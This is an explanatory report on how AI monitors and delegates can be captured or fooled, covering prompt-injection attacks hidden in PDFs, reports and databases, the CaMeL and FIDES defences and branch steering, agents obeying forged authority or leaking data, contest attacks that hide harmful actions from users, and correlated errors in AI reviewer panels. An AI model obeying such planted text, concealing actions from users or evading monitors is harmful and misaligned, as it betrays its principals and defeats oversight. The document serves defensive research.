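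The agents could be cautious for poor reasons too. A researcher emailed two of them, claiming to be their owner and warning that an impostor had taken over the owner's Discord account. Both correctly rejected the story, but they checked it by messaging that Discord account, and a real impostor would have given the same answer. The agents then reassured each other, which added no evidence because both relied on the same account.

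Remembering repeated dealings sometimes protected the agents from persuasion. An agent called Doug had refused a researcher's requests to move files, while another, Mira, had complied. When the two discussed their experiences, Doug pointed out that the researcher was using the same approach on both, and Mira decided to be more careful.

These cases show that such failures can happen, but not how often. Several researchers tried and failed to impersonate an owner before one succeeded.

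### Telling the causes apart

If the residents' agent begins to excuse the factory's breaches after a year of correspondence, the residents can give the latest report and the factory's covering letter to a fresh copy of the agent with no memory. If the fresh copy raises the alarm, something in the stored history has changed the agent's judgment. If it doesn't, they can add a verified label stating that the letter came from the factory. An alarm at this point would suggest that the agent had mistaken the factory's words for those of someone with more authority. If there is still no alarm, the agent may be too agreeable, or the factory may have a good excuse, so a person should check.

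Some of the experiments come close to such a comparison. Ash refused a researcher's requests under one name, then granted privileged requests when the same person used the owner's name in a channel without the earlier history. Both the false identity and the missing memory may have contributed. The customers in Anthropic's office mostly asked for discounts as themselves, so an identity check wouldn't have stopped them. The newsroom experiment combined forged authority, weeks of conversation and an agreeable model. The organisers could have separated these factors by showing the forged minutes to a fresh copy of the model on its first day.

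### Delegates that speak for citizens

A political delegate has to deal with people who disagree with its principal and want to change its position. *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* describes Habermolt, a public platform that Low and Duys built for such delegates. Each agent interviews its principal, stores what it learns in memory, and joins discussions when it is confident that it knows the principal's view on the topic. The agents propose statements that the group might accept, then rank them to choose a winner.

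Influence can begin with the interview. Low and Duys give the example of a parent asked about banning social media for children under 15. Questions about children's mental health push the parent towards a ban, while questions about whether the state should control what teenagers do online push the parent against it. The agent then defends whichever answer it stored.

The agents may agree too easily during the discussion itself. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) ran 1,000 discussions in which agents representing simulated people drafted policies on groups of AI agents. Every discussion ended at the earliest possible round because the agents already agreed. The simulated people were also easily satisfied, so the statements may have been too vague to oppose. Low and Duys likewise found that their system favoured bland statements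 that nobody objected to.

Anthis and colleagues therefore had agents divide a budget among four priorities, so that more money for one meant less for another. They measured how closely the final budget matched what each simulated person wanted:

similarity = 100 − ½ × (sum of the four differences, in percentage points).

If someone wants a split of 40, 30, 20 and 10, and the group chooses 25 for each, the differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15. They add up to 40, so the similarity is 80. Across 5,947 discussions, people got closer to what they wanted when they told their agents to write longer messages, be less cooperative or state their preferences in numbers. Agents that spoke later or ran on Claude Opus 5 also had more influence. Whether an agent argued with logic or with personal stories made no significant difference.

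Numbers at least give the group useful information, but a longer message or a later turn doesn't make an argument better. As in the EPA's rulemaking, the side that supplies more text may gain from the volume alone. Limiting message length and randomizing the speaking order would reduce these advantages.

Anthis and colleagues also tested the system with 746 people. On a ten-point scale, participants rated their satisfaction at 7.6 when they joined the AI agents' discussion themselves, 6.9 when a delegate spoke for them, and 6.1 when a single AI interviewed them and wrote the policy alone. About 80% were moderately or extremely worried that people could manipulate such a system. One participant wrote, "I felt like my agent was steamrolled".

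### One planted opinion in a divided group

The balance of opinion affects how much an attacker can achieve. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) studied models that write a consensus statement for a group, rather than models that act as delegates for individuals. He took opinions that small groups in Britain had written on 62 policy questions, replaced one opinion in each group with a manipulative text, and compared the consensus statements before and after.

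Texts in favour of the proposal turned 79% of originally ambiguous statements and 58% of opposing statements into agreement. Texts against the proposal turned 49% of ambiguous statements and 35% of supportive statements into disagreement.

Arithmetic may explain part of this. If a group is split two to two and the planted text replaces an opponent's opinion, the group appears split three to one, so even an honest summary would lean towards agreement.

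Direct orders in the planted text, and instructions to declare agreement impossible, changed the outcome more often than emotional appeals, invented experts or false statistics. This suggests that the models were often obeying the text rather than being persuaded by it. In nearly all the models, texts that suited right-wing unionist parties also worked better than those that suited left-wing pro-independence parties.

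Gudiño-Rosero then built a defence for one small model, Llama 3.1 8B. Without it, the statement's position changed in 57.9% of cases. A detector that deleted over 99% of the planted texts reduced this only to 47.7%, so most of the remaining errors can't have come from those texts. He notes that such models are bad at counting opinions. Converting each opinion into a position with a list of reasons reduced the rate to 41.6%, and training the model to count the positions before writing reduced it to 20.2%. The full defence also changed about 15% of statements when there was no attack.

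### When a delegate should change its mind

A delegate that never gives way, even to new facts, isn't necessarily faithful, because it could end up defending a view its principal no longer holds. In the experiment by Anthis and colleagues, people changed their own budgets by an average of 15.4 percentage points when they joined the discussion, and by 13.9 points when a delegate spoke for them.

A designer might tell delegates to reconsider when facts refute their principal's reasons. If a resident opposes a bus lane because she thinks it will remove 40 parking spaces, and the council's plan shows that it will remove four, her delegate has grounds to reconsider. But if she opposes the lane because buses would pass her bedroom window, the parking figure doesn't answer her objection, and a delegate that changes sides because of it has been wrongly persuaded, even though the figure is true.

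This rule works only if the delegate has recorded her actual reasons, and whether it has depends on what it asked her. The delegate should also get the plan from the council rather than accept an opponent's summary. A fresh copy of the delegate, given only her interview and the plan, can help show whether the delegate changed its position because of the plan or because of pressure from other delegates.

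The resident is the best judge of whether her delegate was right to change sides, but she may never check. Low and Duys let people correct what their agents had said, and tried emailing each person the position they were most likely to disagree with. Low and Duys found that getting people to return was at least as hard as representing their views or combining them. A cautious delegate could tell the group about the new parking figure but keep opposing the bus lane until the resident replies.

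## Separating commands from untrusted text: the CaMeL design

The newspaper's shopkeeping agents suspected that the board minutes were forged and then obeyed them, because nothing outside the conversation enforced their refusal. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduced CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design that uses ordinary software for enforcement. CaMeL limits what an agent can do after reading a hostile document, even if the document completely fools the model, but it does much less to protect the agent's conclusions.

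### Warnings, training and filters

Telling a model to treat everything in a document as information, never as instructions, is the simplest defence, but a model can know this rule and still break it. In *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, Howard (2026) gave two AI assistants, Claude and Codex, a five-question algebra quiz as a PDF whose text layer contained a sixth question that didn't appear on the page. Codex wrote that it treated notes addressed to AI as content rather than instructions, and then solved the sixth question. Claude also solved it, saying it had included the question for completeness. Both ignored other hidden requests, including one to name their maker and version. Howard ran each version of the quiz only once per assistant. The extra algebra problem was harmless, but the hidden text still led both assistants to do work that nobody had asked them to do.

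Developers also train models to resist instructions in documents. Some filter documents before the model reads them, mark untrusted text, or repeat the task after the document.

Models have become much better at resisting prompt injection. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran 949 attacks on each of five models. With no defence outside the model, 36.1% succeeded against GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and none against GPT-5.5. In its June 2026 system card, a report on a new model's abilities and risks, Anthropic says that Mythos 5 achieved the best result yet on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan.

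Developers' own tests still find that models are vulnerable, especially to attacks hidden in the kind of text a monitor reads. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives figures from August 2026 for GPT-5.6 Sol: about 0.05% of attacks typed directly by a user succeeded, compared with 3.77% of those hidden in emails, web pages and other material.

Attacks are more likely to succeed when attackers can keep trying. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's February 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.6, an older model. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attack attempts failed. When the model operated a computer through its screen without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Safeguards reduced the latter figure to 57.1%. If every attempt had an independent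 17.8% chance, eight would have been enough to reach 79%, so some targets must be much more resistant than others. Peters-Gill and colleagues note that in large-scale tests, attackers who adapted to the defence succeeded against every frontier model tested.

### A planner, a reader and an interpreter

CaMeL builds on a design that the programmer Simon Willison proposed in April 2023 in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023). He imagined an assistant called Marvin that updates his to-do list from an email. Someone could send him an email telling Marvin to delete all his messages. To guard against this, he proposed splitting the work between two models. A *privileged* model receives the user's request and can use tools but never reads untrusted text, which is left to a *quarantined* model that has no tools.

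The privileged model can still pass results from one step to another without seeing them. For example, it might use the quarantined model to find an address in an email and store it under a name such as ADDRESS. It then writes an instruction to send a file to ADDRESS, and ordinary software fills in the real address when the instruction runs. The privileged model never sees the email, so commands in the email can't reach it.

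With this pattern, the privileged model can still choose the right action but carry it out with the wrong data. An attacker can trick the quarantined model into returning the attacker's own address, and the privileged model will then send the file there without detecting the substitution.

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning) closes this gap with *information-flow control*, which tracks where each piece of data came from and limits what it may influence. The privileged model acts as a planner. It sees only the principal's request and descriptions of the available tools, and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program can call the quarantined model, which acts as a reader, to extract facts from untrusted text.

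An interpreter, which is ordinary software rather than a language model, runs the program. It labels every value with its sources and who may see it. If the program combines two values, the result carries the labels of both. Before each action, the interpreter checks the labels against rules the system's designers wrote, and allows or refuses the action.

### One emissions report, step by step

Suppose the residents ask their agent to read the factory's third-quarter report, compare its sulphur dioxide emissions with the permit limit of 40 tonnes, and send a verdict to their committee. Before anyone opens the report, the planner writes a program like this:

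```
report = read_report("factory", "Q3")
tonnes = ask_reader("Total sulphur dioxide in tonnes?", report, number)
if tonnes > 40:
    send("committee", "Breach", tonnes)
else:
    send("committee", "No breach", tonnes)
```

The interpreter fetches the report and labels it as coming from the factory. It gives the report and the question to the reader, which must answer with a number. That number also gets the factory's label. The interpreter compares it with 40, which came from the residents, and prepares the message. Under one rule, only the residents may decide who receives a verdict. The word "committee" came from their request, so the interpreter sends the message.

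Suppose the factory emitted 52 tonnes and hid a line in the report telling the agent to email the residents' private files to the factory's lawyers. The planner never receives this line. The reader does, but it can't send email, and the interpreter accepts only a number from it. The program has no step that opens the residents' files, and the report can't add one or change the email's recipient. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that an injection that reaches the reader can only alter the value of a variable.

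The labels matter if the residents ask the agent to send its verdict to the inspector named in the report. The factory wrote the report, so it could name one of its own employees. Willison's two models alone would send the message, but CaMeL's interpreter would block it because the address is labeled as coming from the factory.

The hidden line could instead tell the reader to answer 31. This is a valid number, so if the reader does, the interpreter compares it with 40 and reports to the committee that there was no breach. The verdict is wrong even though the program ran as the planner wrote it and the interpreter enforced every rule. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, call this attack *branch steering*. The attacker can't add a new path to the program but can influence which existing path it takes, and in a monitor that path determines the verdict.

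The factory can also mislead the monitor without a hidden instruction, by printing 31 in the report or leaving out start-up emissions. A reader that works correctly will still return the false figure. CaMeL records that the number came from the factory but cannot check whether it is true.

The factory has more influence over the result if the residents also ask for a summary of its explanation, because the reader must then return text instead of a number. The factory can write its report to persuade or instruct the reader to describe a serious breach as a brief deviation during maintenance. The interpreter will deliver that description to the committee, because the residents asked for a summary of the factory's words.

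### What the protection costs

Researchers usually test these designs on *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark with 97 realistic tasks and 629 security tests. Its simulated agents do office work, use Slack, manage bank accounts and plan travel. In a security test, something the agent reads contains an attacker's instruction, and the attack succeeds if the agent achieves the attacker's goal, such as paying the wrong person.

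*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) states that CaMeL stops nearly all of these attacks with comparable task performance. Later tests by other teams confirm its security but find a much larger loss of useful function, particularly when the interpreter's rules are switched on. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), Garby, Gordon and Sands ran CaMeL three times on each of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks. The attack figures below count only runs that finished.

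| Model | Rules | Ordinary tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Off | 67% | 1 of 240 |
| GPT-5.2 | On | 38% | 0 of 231 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | Off | 71% | 4 of 382 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | On | 38% | 0 of 357 |

Even without the rules, very few attacks succeeded. In about two thirds of the combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed an action that would never appear in a program for the user's task, so keeping the planner away from the data was enough to stop the attack. The rules stopped the remaining attacks but nearly halved the number of tasks that CaMeL completed. These figures are imprecise because there were only 16 tasks, though the drop in completed tasks was similar for both models.

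Such rules reduce the number of tasks completed outside banking too. Garby and colleagues cite a test in which a similar system, TypeGuard, completed 15 of AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks with its rules off and eight with them on. CaMeL completed seven under the same conditions.

Some of this loss occurs because CaMeL's planner has to write code for files it hasn't seen. An ordinary agent can look at a file and work out its format, but the planner needs a precise description of what every tool returns. The loss is smaller with stronger models. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested a system in which several agents, each running CaMeL without rules, worked together on professional tasks. CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest.

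But better models can't complete tasks that the rules block. For example, some of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a bill from a file and pay it. A rule that stops untrusted text from choosing the payee also stops the agent from paying the bill.

The residents might lose less than the owner of a general assistant, because their agent does the same job every quarter. They could have a programmer check one program, then reuse it for each new report. They would need a new program only if the permit or the report's format changed.

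### FIDES, design patterns and later systems

Microsoft's FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), also combines labels with a quarantined model, but it plans one step at a time. It stores untrusted results in variables that the planner can't read. If the next step depends on what an email says, the planner can have the quarantined model answer a yes-or-no question about it and then read the answer. A single yes or no is very unlikely to carry a prompt injection, so the rules can allow it to influence an action.

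In tests with GPT-4o, now an old model, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and none against FIDES with its rules on. The same rules also stopped every attack on the ordinary agent, but they cut the share of Slack tasks it completed from 93% to 20%. FIDES completed more of them, 48%, because it could hide untrusted text from the planner and keep working, whereas the ordinary agent lost permission to act once it had read any.

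For a monitor, however, a yes or no can be the entire verdict. If the residents' agent asks the quarantined model whether the factory broke its limit, a one-word answer can't carry a command to email the residents' files, but it can still be a false "no" that benefits the factory.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) describes six ways to build an agent so that untrusted text can't trigger a harmful action. In the most restrictive, the model only picks from a list of approved actions and never sees their results. In another, the agent plans all its actions in advance. If told to email today's schedule to the user's boss, it will email only the boss, but a malicious calendar entry can still change the message. The six also include Willison's two-model design and CaMeL's method of having the model write a program.

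One of their patterns does protect some judgments. An employer can have a separate model read each CV and return only scores or facts in a fixed format, which ordinary software then uses to rank the applicants. A hidden instruction in one CV can't make the system reject everyone who worked for a rival company, because no model reads two CVs together. The applicant can still inflate their own score. Likewise, if the residents monitored five factories, using a separate model for each factory's report would keep one report from affecting the verdicts on the other four factories, but it could still affect the verdict on its own.

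The systems that followed in 2026 are research projects, and several fix particular weaknesses in CaMeL. CaMeL checks each action just before it happens, so it may do a lot of work before a rule stops it. It also has no natural way to require that something eventually happens. Software by Nikolaou and colleagues checks the whole program before it starts. It turns the program into a diagram of its possible states, then searches every path for a rule violation. If it finds one, it describes the path to the planner, which tries again. The residents could use this to require that every program that opens a report ends with a verdict or a request for human help.

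Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. The planner has to prepare for pop-ups, failed clicks and pages it has never seen, so an average plan contains 41 tool calls, compared with about five in AgentDojo. Their system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models.

Connecting several protected agents can undo the protection. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a group of agents, each running CaMeL, to send a summary of job applicants to a coworker on Slack. The applicant database contained a hidden instruction to send the data to an outside email address. The coordinating agent correctly treated the summary as untrusted, but pasted it into its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent took the whole request as an order from its user and emailed the data to the outsider. The researchers solved this by giving the agents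 separate channels for instructions and data. In their main test, the average success rate of attacks was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and zero with the separate channels.

The interpreter can also contain mistakes. Garby and colleagues found that when a CaMeL program inserted an untrusted value into text, the interpreter began to treat that value as trusted. They built an alternative whose interpreter comes with computer-checked proofs about how information can flow. With GPT-5.2, their agent completed 75% of the banking tasks with its rules always on. To achieve this, it may *endorse* some untrusted data, explicitly allowing it to influence an action. The planner decides what to endorse before it sees any data.

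### Protected actions, exposed judgments

Only two of 1,296 attacks succeeded against Garby and colleagues' agent, both in the same situation. The user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, but an attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. The agent followed the user's instruction and so made the attacker's payment. The CaMeL team's evaluation also included a successful attack of this kind, which they considered outside the threats CaMeL should stop. Garby and colleagues call such cases the "semantic limit" of information-flow defences.

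This limit always affects a monitor, because its job is to read what someone else wrote and draw a conclusion from it. Benchmarks built around harmful actions can therefore make a monitor look safer than it is. When Costa and colleagues reviewed the attacks that AgentDojo had counted as successful, they excluded some that changed only the agent's text, without altering its actions or leaking secrets. That is reasonable in a test of whether an agent can be made to misuse its tools, but it can leave out attacks that do harm through the text itself, such as when a hotel's planted text gets an agent to recommend it to a traveller who asked which hotel is best.

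Stricter rules don't solve this. If the residents forbid any verdict that depends on the factory's data, their agent can never reach one. If they endorse the data, the factory regains its influence. The residents can't discard the report if it contains the only figures, whereas code reviewers could discard a contributor's description because they still had the code to examine.

Having a second model read the same text may help against hidden commands, since a line that fools one model may not fool another. Foerster and colleagues considered similar checks for agents that use a screen, such as comparing the screen with the page's code or asking another model for a second opinion. They also designed attacks to show the limits of both checks. Advertisers can put a fake cookie notice in the code as well as on the screen, and tiny changes to an image can make a model give an answer that looks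 right to the checker. A second model would not help against a false figure in the factory's report, because both models would copy it correctly.

CaMeL's labels could still help the residents' agent show how well its verdicts are supported. The interpreter can detect when a verdict rests entirely on data from the factory. The residents could let the agent raise an alarm on that basis, since a factory has little reason to report a breach that didn't happen. For a verdict of "no breach", they could require a figure from another source, such as the regulator or a sensor in a neighbour's garden. If there was none, the agent would tell the committee that the factory reports 31 tonnes and that nobody has checked this figure.

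## What the cases share, and which safeguards carry over to AI agents

With CaMeL, the residents can see that a figure came only from the factory, but somebody still has to check it against another source. Most of the earlier cases came to light through a similar check, when people compared a monitor's verdict with a second measurement, with its verdict on the same code with a different description, or with the money left in the till.

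| Case | Main channel | Who supplied the evidence | Did the monitor's aims change? | How people found out | What helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPA air toxics rules | Volume | Mostly industry | No sign of it | Researchers counted contacts, comments and changes | Several proposals, none tested on these rules |
| Gujarat's pollution auditors | Choice and payment of the auditor | The auditors, who often invented readings | No, they wanted repeat business from the start | Back-checks | Random assignment, central payment, back-checks and bonuses together |
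| Papers and court filings | Commands | Authors and litigants | For one task, if the model obeyed | Readers noticed the hidden text | More resistant models |
| Ads and web pages | Commands | Sellers and site owners | For one task, if the model obeyed | Researchers searched the pages' code | Keeping the page's structure, or a trusted reference |
| AI code review | Framing | Contributors | No, but some models objected less | Researchers changed the wording and kept the code | Removing the contributor's text |
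| Office shops | Repeated dealings and false authority | Customers | Sometimes, as when the newsroom's agents gave up on profit | Free goods and losses | Fixed procedures for quoting prices |

The EPA's rules are an exception, because nobody can observe what the agency would have written from a balanced record.

None of these cases shows selection of evidence on its own. It may still be common, because it is hard to detect. Hidden commands and floods of comments leave text to examine, but there is no record of a reading that the factory never took.

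### Break-in or capture

A sceptic could say that hidden commands don't belong in this table. If someone breaks into an inspector's office and swaps a page of the report, the factory hasn't captured the inspector, because the inspector's judgment hasn't changed. White text in a PDF seems similar. It doesn't work by persuading the model that the factory is right, and a new session without the text works as well as ever. The label matters because people respond to a break-in with better locks, but to capture by changing who picks the monitor, what it reads and who checks it.

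Some evidence supports the sceptic. The texts that Gudiño-Rosero planted among citizens' opinions seem to have worked more by command than by persuasion. If developers could perfectly separate instructions from data, hidden commands would stop working.

But the working test for capture is based on a monitor's errors and their cause, whatever the method. A hidden line in one report causes a single error, which isn't systematic, but a factory that adds the line every quarter causes repeated errors in its own favour. The residents are then no better off than they would be with a bribed inspector.

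Commands and persuasion also overlap. The "military glasses" page, for example, contained both a request for approval and a claim of prior clearance. A reviewer that relied on this claim would have made the same mistake as a person who accepts a forged certificate.

A hidden command, unlike the usual break-in, may leave no signs that the victim can see. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public contest in which most attacks counted only if the agent did something harmful and its final answer gave no hint of it. In one scenario, contestants had to make the agent mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary its user had requested. The user would have had no reason to doubt that summary. The 464 contestants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. The success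 rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because contestants could see the agent's earlier conversation, which real attackers seldom can.

The sceptic's objection fails for framing, selection and volume. Projects ask contributors to describe their changes, American law requires the EPA to consider comments, and the residents want to read the factory's report. The factory doesn't breach security when it words a true report favourably, leaves out a monitoring station or attaches 3,000 pages. It therefore makes sense to treat a hidden command as a security fault that can lead to capture, and to use security tools against it first. Framing, selection and volume call for safeguards like those designed for human monitors.

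### Who supplies the agent

Having monitors chosen and paid independently of the parties they monitor, as in Gujarat, works on monitors that want the next contract. With an AI agent, it is the company supplying the agent that wants the contract, rather than the agent itself.

Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, worry about AI agents controlled by companies that run search engines, online shops and social media, or by AI companies that hope to join them. They contrast these *platform agents*, which serve the company's interests, with *agent advocates*, which users control and which act only for them, as a lawyer acts for a client. In their view, today's platforms are more like matchmakers who go back and forth between two people, but who serve their own interests and also set the rules. A platform's agent could steer a shopper towards the platform's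 own goods or towards sellers that pay for it, and the shopper would check less than before. The agent would also learn its user's habits over the years, which would make it hard to switch to another.

They expect platform agents to come first, because platforms already have users and data and want to recover the billions they have spent on AI. To change this, they propose public investment in open models and computing power, and rules that stop platforms from blocking users' own agents. Agents would carry credentials that identify who is responsible for their actions. Clearinghouses, modelled on payment systems, would keep agents from manipulating one another and let users seek redress.

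Kapoor and colleagues consider several objections. Platform agents may be more convenient, and platforms have more experience with security. Nobody knows how to guarantee that an agent stays loyal to its user. A company that builds loyal agents also needs to make money and may later change course. Past attempts to decentralise the internet often failed. Kapoor and colleagues reply that any move towards user control is worthwhile, and that agents have an advantage earlier tools lacked. An agent could combine feeds from several social networks, for example, so its user could leave one network without losing touch with people on it.

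The objection about profit is the most serious one for a monitor. The residents could reduce the conflict of interest by paying a supplier that does no business with the factory. They could also run an open model on their own computer, so that no supplier could change it without their knowledge. But an agent that serves only the residents still has to read what the factory wrote, and a small open model may be easier to fool than a platform's best model.

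### Fresh sessions and planted breaches

Rotating inspectors guards against their becoming too familiar with the people they inspect. An AI agent's familiarity comes from its stored notes, letters and links, so the residents can rotate the agent by starting a fresh session without that material, which is much easier than replacing a human inspector.

A fresh copy of the same model still checks for the same things, though, so the factory could adapt to it as Florida's restaurants did to their usual inspectors. To find new problems, the residents need a different model or different questions. They can still reuse some material from earlier quarters by verifying the permit terms, past readings and confirmed breaches once and giving these to the new session without the correspondence with the factory.

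An agent has nothing to lose from a failed back-check, so checking its work mainly tells its principal how reliable it is. The residents could plant breaches in copies of old reports and count how many the agent misses. They should test each breach twice, once with the bare figures and once with the kind of explanation the factory writes. If the agent catches 18 of 20 breaches with the bare figures but only 12 with the explanations, the factory's wording is affecting its judgment.

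A short test can make an agent look more reliable than it is. An agent that misses 5% of breaches has about a 5% chance of catching 59 in a row, since 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.05. The residents would need about 59 catches without a miss to be reasonably confident that the agent's true miss rate is below 5%. An agent can complete that many tests in an afternoon, though a human inspector would find them tedious.

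Planted breaches reveal only the weaknesses the residents think to test. They also can't show whether the factory's real figures are true, so someone still has to measure the air. Tests of agents that monitor other AI systems have a further limitation, because models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

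### When reviewers share a weakness

The residents might use several models at once, hoping that one catches what another misses. Suppose the factory's explanation fools each of three reviewers 20% of the time, and the residents follow the majority. If the reviewers' errors are independent, the explanation fools the majority when it fools exactly two reviewers or all three:

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.096 + 0.008 = 10.4%.

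With nine independent reviewers, the chance that the explanation fools the majority falls to 2%. But three copies that always give the same answer are no better than one reviewer, so the explanation fools them 20% of the time.

Different models fall somewhere in between. A simple approximation assumes that the three reviewers act as one in a share *ρ* of cases and independently in the rest. The correlation between any two reviewers' errors is then also *ρ*, where 0 means their errors are unrelated and 1 means they always err together.

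| Correlation of errors | Majority fooled | All three fooled |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.4% | 0.8% |
| 0.39 | 14.1% | 8.3% |
| 0.77 | 17.8% | 15.6% |
| 1 | 20% | 20% |

The last column applies if the residents investigate whenever any reviewer raises an alarm. This rule is much safer than a majority vote if errors are independent, but it loses most of its advantage when they are strongly correlated. It also produces more false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly accuses the factory in 10% of clean quarters, three independent reviewers would raise at least one false alarm in 27% of those quarters.

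The two middle correlations come from measurements of real models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven model families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The majority answer of 100 people counted as correct. On the main set of 1,000 sentence pairs, the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent votes that the panel is worth:

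9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2.

The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. If the models' errors had been independent, the panel would have been right about 94% of the time, and we would expect all nine models to be wrong together on fewer than one pair. They were all wrong on 51. People often disagree about such sentences, so some of these "errors" may be defensible readings. But Kohli's figures for human annotators are 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes across three datasets, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the models.

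The correlation of 0.77 comes from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

Majority voting can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

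A firm that uses one AI system to monitor another has some reason to buy them from different companies, but this helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Models acting as judges also overrated models that were less accurate, especially those from their own company, because the judges accepted mistakes they would have made themselves.

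Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why diversity may achieve little. If two reviewers accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and *ρ* is the correlation of their errors, then the share of false claims that both accept is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

One study tested 15 open models, using simple classifiers to read verdicts from the models' internal activity. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 with one kind of classifier, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

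The formula suggests that choosing a more accurate reviewer often reduces shared errors more than choosing a less correlated one. If two reviewers each accept 20% of false claims, lowering their correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 cuts the share of false claims that both accept from about 10% to 8%. Replacing one of them with a reviewer that accepts only 10% cuts it to about 6%, with the correlation still at 0.36.

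Gorbett and colleagues also propose a check that doesn't require knowing the right answers. The residents could ask two models to judge the claim that the factory emitted more than 40 tonnes and, separately, the claim that it emitted 40 tonnes or less. If both models accept both claims, both have made a mistake. The check misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. A persuasive report would probably cause this consistent error, so the check is better at finding confused reviewers than captured ones.

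All these studies measured mistakes that nobody was trying to cause. The prompt-injection contest gives more direct evidence on deliberate attacks. Dziemian and colleagues found that attacks that beat the most resistant model worked on other models 44% to 81% of the time, so a factory that can fool the residents' best model may well fool a weaker backup too. They also published 95 attacks that beat Qwen, an open model, but no closed model. These attacks were chosen because they hadn't transferred, so the set can't show how often attacks on weaker models work on others.

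The residents can make errors more independent by giving the reviewers different information. One could read the whole report, another only the table of readings, and a third the data from a neighbour's sensor. The factory's explanation can't sway the second and third reviewers because they never see it.

### Investigators, judges and opposed advocates

Institutions often don't let the person who deals with a suspect also rule on the case. The residents could have one model extract the readings, with page numbers, and a second model or ordinary software compare them with the permit. As in CaMeL, the second stage would never see the factory's prose. This depends on little of the factory's influence passing between the stages. If the first model passes on a written summary, its bias may carry over to the second model.

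Another option is two opposed advocates. Economists value this arrangement for the facts the advocates find, while AI researchers are more interested in whether argument between models exposes mistakes. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed *debate*, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person or weaker model decides between them.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported an early success with debate. Two copies of a model argued over a question about a short story the judge hadn't read, and software confirmed which quotations were genuine. For comparison, a single model argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time. The table shows how often judges chose the right answer.

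| Judge | No help | One advocate | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Person | 60% | 78% | 88% |

A single advocate can hide relevant evidence from a judge. In a 2023 experiment described in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), this caused many of the human judges' errors.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate on nine tasks. Debate beat a single advocate with a randomly assigned side on all of them. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate helped when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see, but results were mixed on tasks where the judge had the same information as the debaters. When a single advocate chose its own side, the judge found it equally convincing whether it was right or wrong.

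Models are much stronger now, but results are still mixed. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a weaker model judge a proposed solution to a programming or logic problem, given a critic's opinion of it. In three of five model pairings, the critic raised the judge's F1 score by 7 to 16 points compared with a single advocate, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting errors, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism instead of checking it. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule. But one critique gave nearly all the benefit and rebuttals added nothing measurable, so the residents could get most of the value from one good critic.

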